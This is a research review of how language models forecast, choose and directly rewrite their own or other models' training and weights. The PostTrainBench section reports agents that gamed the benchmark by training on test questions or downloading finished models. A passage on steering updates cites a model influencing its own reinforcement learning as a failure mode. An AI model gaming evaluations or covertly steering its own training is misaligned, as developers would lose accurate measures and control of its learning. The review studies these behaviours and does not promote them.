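None of these experiments change the weights. Suppose the network with w = 2 gets an input of 1, and something adds 3 to its output, giving 5. The next time it gets the same input, the output is 2 again. If an update changes w to 5 instead, the network outputs 5 every time it gets that input.

In Baldelli and colleagues' experiment, the effect lasted for many rounds in the Qwen models because the earlier scores stayed in the input. A new conversation would start without those scores. Li and colleagues make a similar point about animals, which usually practise for hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in their synapses. They suggest repeating the animal experiments with drugs that disrupt these changes to see how much control remains.

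To steer a lasting update, a model would have to influence something that determines it, such as the training data or the measure of error, both of which developers normally choose. A model does not need to know how an update would change billions of weights to keep the concept of aquariums active while copying a sentence. Jang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that a model deliberately influencing its own reinforcement learning is a possible failure mode. A model could also read its activations before editing its weights, but only the change to the weights would last.

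### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A system that could predict how training would change it could make better-informed choices about its training. Most work on self-prediction has instead tested whether a model can predict its present behaviour or explain its present computations, which is easier.

The usual design trains two models on the same facts about one of them. If the model that the facts describe makes better predictions, it may be using information that the other cannot get. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found such an advantage when models learned to explain their own internal processes, for example by predicting the effect of replacing some of their activations. The models explained themselves better than other models did, including more capable ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage when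 Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's behaviour.

The type of question may explain the difference, since an outsider can learn from training examples how a model behaves but learns less from them about its internal processes. An advantage also need not come from introspection. Lindsey describes an argument by Song and colleagues that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

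Training a model to predict itself also changes the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that this training made models much better at predicting their own bias towards agreement, but also altered that bias. In one test, a Llama model changed so much that its predictions partly described how it had behaved earlier. A system that directs its own learning may therefore need to update its self-description after each round of training, including the training that produced the description.

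### Predicting what training will do

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest available test of whether a model can reason about its own learning. The experiments involved fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A narrow flaw in that data can make the model misbehave in many other ways. Before each run, a forecaster estimated the probability that a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception, would become significantly more common.

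About 22% of the test cases had this outcome, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right about 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.653, the best result among the models that they simply asked for a forecast. Models that forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning did worse than chance.

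A simple statistical formula scored 0.801 by combining a language model's ratings of the training data with how often the target model already misbehaved and how often the problem had appeared after other fine-tuning runs. The formula drew on more data than the models that forecast their own fine-tuning, which saw 100 training examples and no results from other runs, while the model that rated the data could search all 1,000 examples. But the formula did not use the target's activations or weights, so an outsider can predict a good deal about a model's learning from the data and past results.

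Language models have had more success with other training forecasts:

- In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five frontier models predicted the effects of 288 experiment ideas that language models had proposed. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results.
- *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked models to forecast the course of training runs. On fine-tuning runs, the best scored 0.63 to 0.65 on a measure of forecasting skill, against 0.55 for a curve-fitting method. On reinforcement learning, scores for the commercial models ranged from −0.15 to 0.43.
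- *AutoDataBench* (2026) had models predict the test score after each change they made to a set of training data. On a retrieval task, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong by only 0.64 points on average, and forecasts generally became more accurate after the first few results. Making forecasts did not seem to help the models choose better changes, however. In four of six comparisons, their best score was lower than the average for runs without forecasts.

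These tasks require knowledge of how training works, but not knowledge of oneself. The evidence on whether models can forecast the effects of their own training is thin and comes mainly from Chen and colleagues' study. That study measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and tested five target models, most of them less capable than the outside forecasters. The target models could therefore have done poorly because they were worse at forecasting in general. In a fairer test, two equally capable models would each predict how the same fine-tuning data would affect both of them, using the same past results. If each model predicted the effects on itself better than the other model did, that would be some evidence that it knew something about how it learns.

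## Experiments in which language models choose their own training

A model that cannot predict how training will change it can still influence the result by choosing its training data, which determine what it can learn through gradient descent.

Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. It can ask whether the threshold is higher or lower than any number, and the answer is always correct. It asks about 0.5, learns that the threshold is higher, and asks about 0.75 next. Each answer halves the interval that must contain the threshold, so after 10 answers the interval is 1/1024 wide. If the points are random instead, most of them fall outside the interval and add no information. After n random points the interval is about 2/n wide on average, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 points to do as well.

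Both learners keep the interval that fits all the answers so far. Choosing the questions reduces the number of labels needed by about 99% without changing that rule. But the answers must be correct and come from outside the learner. If the first answer is wrong, the learner spends its other nine questions searching the wrong half. If the learner makes up the answers, it ends with an equally narrow interval that is unrelated to the true threshold. This matters for language models because they often write their own training examples, including the answers.

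### SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained models to write useful training data for themselves. Their method, SEAL, leaves the arithmetic of each update to gradient descent, unlike systems that change weights without training. In its main experiment it works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it. This list is the self-edit.
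2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy becomes the self-edit's score.
4. After trying five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the program picks the best one for each passage and fine-tunes the model to write lists like those.

The last step is a simple form of reinforcement learning that favours lists that teach the model well, regardless of how they read. The same list can help one version of a model more than another, so Zweiger and colleagues always computed the scores with the current version. The model is given only the passage, not its own weights. It learns from the scores which kinds of text work, which doesn't require it to understand why.

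Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 974 questions about 200 new passages. In one version of the test, the model learned a single passage before answering questions about it. In the other, it learned all 200 together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
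| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so the form of the data mattered a lot. Reinforcement learning raised the score from training on the model's own text by 7.3 points with single passages and by 2.8 points with 200. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages was about seven questions, too few to show that SEAL's text was better. GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model, but it had no feedback about which kinds of text helped Qwen.

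In a second experiment, a smaller Llama model chose training settings as well as data. The tasks came from ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The model could switch on four ways of making extra examples, such as rotating and flipping the puzzle grids. It also set the step size and the number of passes through the data, and decided whether to train on all the text or only on the answers. Without any weight update, the model solved none of the puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, 8 of its 40 self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 29 of 40 afterwards.

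The model solved all eight test puzzles when it trained with settings designed by people. That was almost guaranteed, because Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. Those settings were the same for every puzzle, so the model may have learned one good default. The experiment doesn't show that it can fit its training to a particular puzzle.

SEAL takes a lot of compute because scoring a self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. With three trials per self-edit, one round of the passage experiment needed 750 trials and took about six hours on two H100 data-centre GPUs. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds. Further rounds brought smaller gains.

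People decided most of the process. They chose the passages, wrote the instruction to list implications, and supplied the questions and correct answers. They also chose the fine-tuning method and, in the passage experiment, tuned its settings. So the model controlled the content of its lessons but not how they were scored. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while it can still see the passage, which would let SEAL learn from text without questions. But a model that misread the passage could then repeat its mistake in both the lesson and the test.

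### Agents that run a whole training process

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to make it a useful assistant, a stage called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this work, which is a small version of the research that AI companies want to automate. The agent gets a model to train with up to about 4 billion weights, one target test, internet access and 10 hours on one H100 GPU. It chooses the data, the training method and the hyperparameters. Pairing each of four models with each of seven tests gives 28 tasks.

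In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a Gemma model better at programming. Claude began training it on 203,178 examples, but the training timed out when it was 38% complete. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed the training, then trained again on up to 30,000. The Gemma model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%.

In March 2026, the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across the tasks. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' official versions averaged 51.1%. Much of the gap between 7.5% and 23.2% may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, because the untrained models reached 18.1% when their input included a few examples.

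Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 39.0% for a group of cooperating agents and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol working in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The agents first search a library of more than 300 papers for training methods, then change one part of the process at a time to see which change caused a gain. In a test with one of the four models, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the library search and to 34.2% without the one-change rule. The agents' language model scored 31.7% in an ordinary scaffold, so the way the agents organised their experiments seems to have improved the score. Their 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, since Rank and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent often varied by about two points.

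Some high scores did not come from better training. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training their own. A language model checks for such cheating, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score. The rules allow agents to train on text written by a stronger model that they run locally. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 10 runs. This is a sensible way to train a small model, but it moves existing abilities from one model to another.

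Gao and colleagues also trained a model to do post-training. They collected records of stronger models carrying out 281 kinds of training task, kept 324 good sessions, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. It completed a valid run in 15 of the 28 tasks before this training and in all 28 afterwards. A model can therefore learn to train other models better. Gao and colleagues say they have not yet used it to train an improved successor of itself, which recursion would require.

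None of these results compares agents with human experts at equal compute. Developers typically spend thousands of GPU-hours on an official version, far more than the agent gets, but they build it for many uses, while the agent only has to prepare a model for one test. That narrower goal probably explains how one agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions when Google's own version scored 67%. A fair comparison would give experienced researchers the same model, test and 10 hours on one GPU. The ARC experiment comes closer, because SEAL and the human-designed settings adapted the same small model. The human settings did better.

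### Four rounds with a larger model

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights. They entered it in a public NVIDIA competition to improve a shared model's performance on logic puzzles. The work took several weeks on GPU clusters.

Eight agents worked in each round. One reran the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training procedure. Another agent then compared the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round. Every candidate started from the same original model and training code, which people had written and checked.

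| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human-written baseline) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system stood eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

In the third round, the agents found training data that raised the internal score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. When they gave equations less weight in the training data, the internal score for equations fell but the leaderboard score did not. The agents in the next round were therefore asked to look for changes that might lower the internal score but improve the leaderboard score.

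Shi and colleagues consider this the most important result, because the system "changed what counted as evidence". It found that its internal score no longer worked as a stand-in for its evaluation criterion, and changed its search accordingly. This is useful, and human researchers often fail to do it. But the system did not revise the criterion itself, which would be the hardest case in Koch's classification. People had given it a fixed rule that the leaderboard outranks the internal score, and the agents could not edit that rule.

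The leaderboard score, which Shi and colleagues call held-out, also guided the search after every round. Some of the rise from 0.80 to 0.86 may therefore reflect fitting to that particular leaderboard, which human competitors can do too.

Gains fell from 0.02 in each of the first two rounds to 0.01 in each of the last two. Experience may still have helped, since later gains are usually harder to find. Measuring how much it helped would have required running later rounds without the accumulated instructions and repeating the campaign, which Shi and colleagues ran only once. The system also did not train the model behind its own agents. People, not the system, redesigned the search after an earlier version failed. In that version, specialised agents passed unfinished work to one another.

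### When a model can learn from its own answers

Most changes these agents try do not help. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, only 108 of GPT-5.5's 522 training iterations brought an improvement. The agent still made progress because it could test each result and keep the better ones. SEAL's self-edits also depend on this kind of selection, and any model that learns from its own answers improves only if something can pick out answers better than the ones it usually produces.

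Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. If it trains on all its answers, it has no reason to improve. Now suppose a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 36 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the new training data are correct. In general, if p is the share of correct answers, and the judge accepts a share a of those and a share b of the wrong ones, the share of correct answers after selection is

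pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is higher than p whenever a is greater than b. If the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, the share stays at 40% no matter how many answers it reviews.

A model can judge its own answers, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. For example, checking that 17 × 59 is 1,003 takes one multiplication, while finding the two factors of 1,003 takes a search. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

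Selection can stop working after the first round. Assume the model learns to reproduce the accepted mixture exactly and is now right 67% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are random, a second round raises this to 86%. But suppose the 18 wrong answers all contain a misconception that the judge shares. The judge will accept them all again while still rejecting a tenth of the correct answers, and the share of correct answers among those accepted falls to 64%. To keep improving, the system would need a better judge. Zweiger and colleagues similarly regard methods in which a model supplies its own rewards as limited by the model's current ability to evaluate.

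The judge also has nothing useful to select if the model never solves the problem. A model that solves it 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the stronger models that supplied the examples rarely achieved a measurable gain on difficult mathematics, so the filter removed most of those records. The model trained on the remaining ones stayed weak at AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test.

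Their experiments also show that the choice of filter can matter a lot. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 30.7 when they removed only sessions with bad working habits, 26.1 when they removed only sessions without a measurable gain, and 53.3 when they used both filters. Each filter seems to miss examples that the other removes, although the three training sets also differed in size.

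The need for a judge affects which systems researchers build. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 recent self-improvement systems and found that 69% relied on a target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests or an answer key. Of the 14 others, 10 involved games in simulated worlds. In a separate count of 55 improvement loops across 22 fields, only two were in fields where checking practical work requires laboratory instruments or expert judgment.

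Tan and colleagues conclude that the form of verification limits self-improvement more than the subject does. Models do fairly well on factual tests in law, economics and history, but these fields have few or no improvement loops. Ease of checking still predicted the number of loops after they allowed for how capable models were in each field. However, the survey counts what researchers chose to build, and they naturally start where testing is easy. It therefore shows that few people have tried a loop based on expert judgment, not that one would fail. Most of the evidence for self-improvement thus comes from the tasks where it should be easiest.

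### Training again and again on generated text

If a model trains on its own text without selection, it may get worse. Suppose one in 100 of its texts mentions a rare disease, and the next model trains only on a random sample of 100 of these texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If the new model can reproduce only what it has seen, neither it nor any later model trained this way will mention the disease. Over many generations, such losses narrow the range of text the models produce, a process researchers call model collapse.

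A larger sample only delays the problem. With 1,000 texts, the disease is almost certain to remain after the first generation, but a topic that appears in one of every 1,000 texts has the same 37% chance of disappearing.

The usual reply is that developers can mix human text with generated text. If 10 of the 100 texts in each generation are new and written by people, a lost disease has about a 10% chance of returning each time. If developers keep all the original human texts in the training data, the disease never disappears from the data. Collapse is therefore a danger when models train only on generated text, but using some synthetic data does not make it inevitable.

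An external check, such as a program that tests code, can reject wrong solutions and so keep errors from building up, but it cannot restore a kind of solution that the model no longer produces. It can even speed up the loss of variety if the model keeps practising only the method that passes most often. A system that runs for many generations probably needs both checks and fresh data.

SEAL avoids a closed loop because every passage brings in new information. Zweiger and colleagues also propose models that generate new text for training future models, partly because of a projection that developers will have used all public human text by 2028. Collapse is a more serious worry for that proposal. Rewriting a passage can make its facts much easier to learn, as SEAL's results show, but it does not add facts missing from both the passage and the model. Two rounds of SEAL are too few to show what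 would happen over many generations. Shi and colleagues' system cannot accumulate this kind of damage in its weights, because each candidate starts from the original model.

### Forgetting

A model can lose knowledge even when all its new data are correct and varied. The network with one weight loses the answer 5 when it learns the answer 9. Larger networks can store more, but many facts depend on the same weights, so an update that teaches one fact can disturb others.

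Zweiger and colleagues had a model write self-edits for a series of passages and update its weights after each one. Accuracy on earlier passages fell as the updates accumulated, though it did not collapse. SEAL's reward covered only the current passage, so it did not favour self-edits that preserved older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for doing worse on earlier tasks.

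Rehearsing earlier material also reduces forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) taught models several sets of facts in sequence. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. When each update also included a sample of the earlier material, it retained 84.8%.

Even with rehearsal, a model that learned 3,000 facts in sequence recalled only 31.0% of them, while one that trained on all of them at once recalled 61.2%. In an experiment with a larger model, the model retained old facts well, but its recall of newly taught facts fell from 76% for the first set to 38% for the last. Part of this decline comes from Liu and colleagues' method, which allows only changes small enough to disappear when a program rounds the weights back to their released values. Each update uses up some of the allowed change, so a model trained with ordinary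 fine-tuning might not lose its ability to learn at the same rate.

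## Experiments in which language models rewrite weights directly

SEAL and the post-training agents used gradient descent to calculate new weights, but a program can also write new weights directly. Some small networks are easy to write by hand. For example, a network that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and sums the results will add any two numbers exactly if both weights are 1. Nobody knows how to write out billions of weights that produce fluent text, so editing a language model's weights directly means finding a useful change to weights that training has already set.

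Almost all the evidence on whether language models can rewrite weights directly dates from November 2026. It consists of one blog post and the preprints (papers posted before peer review) that followed within weeks.

### A large model edits a small one

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT began this line of work on 2 November with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read and edited the weights of other networks. *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, describes the main experiment, in which Astra had to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 0.8 billion weights, better at mathematics without gradient descent.

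The small model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating itself. Each answer could be at most 32,768 tokens (word pieces) long, and 85 of the first 96 reached that limit.

Astra could read and change the weights in a Python workspace and run the small model on practice problems up to 50 times. It traced the repetition to a direction in the activations at layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights there, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

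Others have confirmed the edited model's score, but not that Astra can reliably find such an edit. Ling, Zhong and colleagues measured 49.5% on MATH-500 (*Self-WSP*, 2026). Syed measured 52.1%, counting only answers that the model finished (*A Bias in Disguise*, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* points out that Astra is thousands of times larger than the models it edited. In the article, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, suggested that Astra can probably edit other models only because its training covered earlier experiments in which people did the same.

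### A change along one direction

Each layer of a language model uses a table of weights, W, to compute a list of numbers that it adds to the model's activations. Suppose the list has only two numbers. In answers that finish, the activations average (1, 2), and in answers that run out of tokens, they average (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

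If the layer adds (7, 1), the part of this output along u is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. The edit

W → W − 0.05 uuᵀW

removes 5% of that part from whatever the layer writes:

(7, 1) − 0.05 × 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.85, 0.8)

The part along u is now 4.75. An output of (4, −3) has no part along u, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so the edit does not change it. If these two outputs are the columns of W, the edit changes the first column from (7, 1) to (6.85, 0.8) and keeps the second. Mathematicians call such a change rank-one, because every column changes by a multiple of the same vector.

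The 0.05 comes from a later experiment in which a model edited itself. Syed compared Astra's edited weights with the originals and found the same formula with 6 in place of 0.05, applied to 64 columns in each of the two layers. With 6, (7, 1) becomes (−11, −23), and the part along u goes from 5 to −25. Astra therefore reversed the signal and made it five times as strong, although Ling and colleagues describe the edit as removing the direction.

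### What Astra's edit repaired

Qwen3.5-0.8B can also answer without writing out its reasoning first. In that mode, the unedited model scored 41.0% on MATH-500 in Syed's tests, so much of the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% came from restoring an ability the model already had. When Syed switched off written reasoning in the edited model, it scored 37.2%, no better than the unedited model in the same mode.

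Takehi and colleagues also tried Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely gets stuck. Astra could raise the model's MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%, IT之家 reports. The researchers concluded that weight-space programming can remove an obstacle to an existing ability but may not create a new one.

Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, proves that an edit to one layer can only recombine the information that reaches that layer. If the earlier layers produce the same numbers for two questions, no weights in the edited layer can make it treat the questions differently.

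Ordinary training can stop the loops too. Syed had the small model answer practice problems without written reasoning, kept the correct answers, and rewrote them as examples of reasoning that ends. Syed then used gradient descent to train only the weights with the largest slopes. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing between 140 and 139,750 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training took two to nine minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough.

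Syed also tested whether the choice of weights mattered. Training 1,398 weights in random positions gave 16.3%, compared with 42.9% for the same number in positions chosen by slope. With 139,750 weights, about as many as Astra changed, random positions worked as well as chosen ones. That is a small share of the model's weights, but it is plenty for gradient descent to fix this fault.

The two kinds of edit have different strengths. With the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's edits scored at most 46.7%. With 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7%, while one of Syed's scored 39.5%. The model with Astra's edit still reasons at great length, with a median answer of 23,000 tokens. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's raised the score to 62.2%. Astra had therefore found an improvement that this training method had not produced, although the method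 was far quicker.

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), frontier models edited the weights of weaker ones after seeing sixteen examples of a task. Completed edits matched fine-tuning, but the editors also used what they already knew about the task. When they relied on the examples alone, only the strongest editor stayed close to fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the method adds "legibility, not accuracy", since people can read in the weights what the edit does.

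### How a model edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could edit its own weights rather than those of a smaller model. They call this self-rewriting, and mainly studied it in a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights.

A session begins with a diagnosis. The model answers 256 practice mathematics problems and receives the graded answers, along with the share that ran out of tokens. It then works in turns, and in each turn it can do one of these things:

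- run Python code that reads its weights or writes new values into a copy, up to 200 times in all;
- have the original weights, the edited weights or both answer practice problems;
- read the activations that either version produces on a chosen text.

The last two actions share a limit of 20 runs. The Python workspace blocks gradients, optimizers, internet access and running the model inside it. It also rejects edits to the network's input table, final normalisation and output layer, as well as edits that only multiply a whole table of weights by one number. The model doing the editing keeps its original weights throughout the session.

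Most of its evidence comes from paired tests, in which the original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. For each problem, the test subtracts the original's share of correct answers from the edited version's share, and then it averages these differences. Suppose four problems give differences of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, a gain of 25 percentage points. The standard error, which indicates how far chance might move that average, is

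√[(4 × 0.25²) / (4 × 3)] ≈ 0.14

The gain is less than twice the standard error, so four problems are too few to show that the edit helps. Pairing prevents an edit from looking good just because it was tested on easier problems. Some randomness remains, since the software can produce different answers even with the same seed.

In the first version of the experiment, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. The second version added an outside check. Fan and colleagues set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not read or use. After the model chose an edit, the framework tested it on 256 of these problems, with two answers to each, and showed the model the result. The model then decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

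This process can be reflexive in Koch's sense, because a measurement of the model's own activations can lead to the edit. But it does not show introspective access, since the model obtained the measurements through tools, and an engineer or another model with the same tools could have obtained them too.

### Results of the eight sessions

Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions with the outside check. They evaluated each submitted edit on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. They fixed the statistical test in advance. The original model scored 57.2%.

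| Session | The model's edit | Outside check | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | One direction reversed in the last layer | +6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | Withdrawn |
| 5 | Decay setting raised in one layer | +0.2 points | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Decay setting lowered in nine layers | +0.2 points | Withdrawn |
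| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 points | 63.8% |

The gains of 4.0 points in session 2 and 6.6 points in session 8 are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain of 0.5 points in session 1 could easily be. Sessions 1 and 8 did equally well on the outside check, which was good at catching useless edits but poor at ranking the rest. The check's limit of 4,096 tokens may partly explain the poor ranking.

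The best and simplest edit came in session 8, when the model raised a setting called the time-step bias by the same amount in the 48 of its 64 layers that use linear attention. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size record of the text so far and gradually discards old information, and the time-step bias affects how fast it does so. According to the model's explanation, the edit makes these layers forget faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less.

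In the first version of the experiment, the model compared its layer 8 activations in 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens. It then made a rank-one edit that weakened the direction between the two groups by 5% in two weight matrices. It had already tried editing later layers, where the groups differed most, but those edits made it worse. The final edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6% in the model's own tests on 39 practice problems, but by only 1.1 points on the 490 held-out problems. The model's tests were a poor guide to the held-out result because it had used the practice problems to find the edit and had tested itself with a lower token limit.

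### Finishing more answers

Most of the improvement seems to come from finishing more answers. The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers to the held-out problems. The edit from session 8 reduced this share by 7.5 points, to 26.1%, and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. The edit from session 2 reduced the share by 4.8 points and raised accuracy by 4.0. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered, whereas the edited model finished.

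The token limit has a large effect by itself. In the starting diagnoses, the unedited 27B model got 18.8% of the practice problems right with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 61.7% with 16,384. Nearly all the answers it finished were correct. A higher limit might therefore recover many of the same answers as an edit, but it would use more computation each time. The edit is still useful because it adds no computation per answer. But these results are better evidence that the model can stop wasting tokens than that it can solve harder problems.

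### Do the gains accumulate?

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. In their chart, it rises from 57.2% to 57.8%, then to 61.3% and finally to 63.8%. However, every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains do not accumulate across sessions, as The Rio Times also observed.

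The sessions differed only in their random seed, so their order was arbitrary. If session 8 had come first and session 1 last, the same edits would have produced a final model that scored 57.8%. Three different scores in random order ascend one time in six.

The eight sessions therefore resemble eight separate attempts at the same task, two of which succeeded. No edited model carried out a session, so the sessions cannot show whether one improvement made the next one easier. Syed's combined edit shows that separate edits can sometimes add up, but not whether an edited model becomes a better editor.

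### Why the smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. The 2B model made no edits. Nine in ten of its code runs failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

The 4B model ran 17 paired tests. In each one, the original weights solved 40 to 50% of the problems and the edited weights solved none. The model kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no test could reveal harm. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5% to zero.

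Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. That is plausible, but for each of the three smaller models they report only one complete session on the model's own weights. The 27B model made a significant gain in two of its eight sessions with the outside check. If each smaller model had the same one-in-four chance of success, all three would still fail about 42% of the time.

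The details of the sessions are stronger evidence than the outcomes. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights and kept doing so even when their test results didn't justify it. The 27B model took measurements before editing and dropped edits that failed. Fan and colleagues say that scale added "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself".

### Repairing a damaged copy

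When an edit fails to help, either the model is a poor editor or no edit would have worked. To distinguish these explanations, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model, so that a repair certainly existed. They overwrote eight rows in one table of weights in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the table's normal variation, after noise at 60 times that variation had hardly affected the model.

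The damaged copy solved none of the held-out problems. The undamaged model then acted as the editor. It was told only that some values in the copy were corrupt, not which ones or how.

The model first suspected the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then divided the largest weight in each table it examined by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged table and at most about 162 in the others. The model capped every weight in the damaged table at 15 times the median, which reduced the largest weight in the damaged rows from 10.1 to 0.108, close to the original maximum of 0.071. This did not restore the original values, but the remaining errors were small enough for the rest of the network to tolerate.

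Accuracy on 200 held-out problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model had also misdiagnosed the damage as widespread and capped weights in 19 healthy tables. When Fan and colleagues applied only the model's change to the damaged table, accuracy reached 55.0%, so capping the healthy tables had lowered accuracy by 22 points.

The repair also improved performance on tasks that were not used to find it. On six sets of image problems, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%.

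None of the smaller models repaired its own damaged copy. The 9B model's code printed a statistic showing that the weights in the damaged table were about eight times as spread out as those in any other table, but the model did not mention it.

An intact model repaired a faulty copy of itself, so the experiment doesn't match Fan and colleagues' comparison to a physician who falls ill and treats themself. The copy produced only broken or repetitive text and could hardly have carried out the repair. The experiment shows that a model can diagnose a fault in a network with its own design, but not that a faulty model can diagnose itself.

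### Repairs without a language model

A short program can also compare the largest weight in each table with the median. Yao built a fixed procedure that measures a network, uses rules to choose among a few kinds of repair, tests the result and undoes any change that does not help. One rule flags a table if its ratio of largest to median weight is more than four times the usual ratio in that network. This rule would probably have found the damaged table in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

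Yao reports that the procedure scored 83.3% at choosing repairs, compared with 33.3% for a 27B language model with the same tools. For familiar kinds of fault, a language model may therefore use more compute than the procedure and choose repairs less reliably. But a person had to work out the procedure's rules in advance. The 27B model in Fan and colleagues' experiment devised its own test without a list of fault types, and that ability might matter more when a fault is unexpected.

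### What models can read in weights

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) examined how much a language model understands of the weights it reads. The model could not run code or the network it was studying. The paper describes the model's reading as "local arithmetic plus priors", not as tracing how information flows through the weights. Prior knowledge can be enough to guess what a network does without looking at its weights. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs probably recognises handwritten digits, because a famous dataset of such digits has images of 28 × 28 pixels and ten classes.

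The same paper summarises a result from Takehi and colleagues that also suggests limits. Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play, but it could not identify from the weights alone which of two language models was more likely to flatter users. It could identify the model when allowed to inspect both models' attention patterns.

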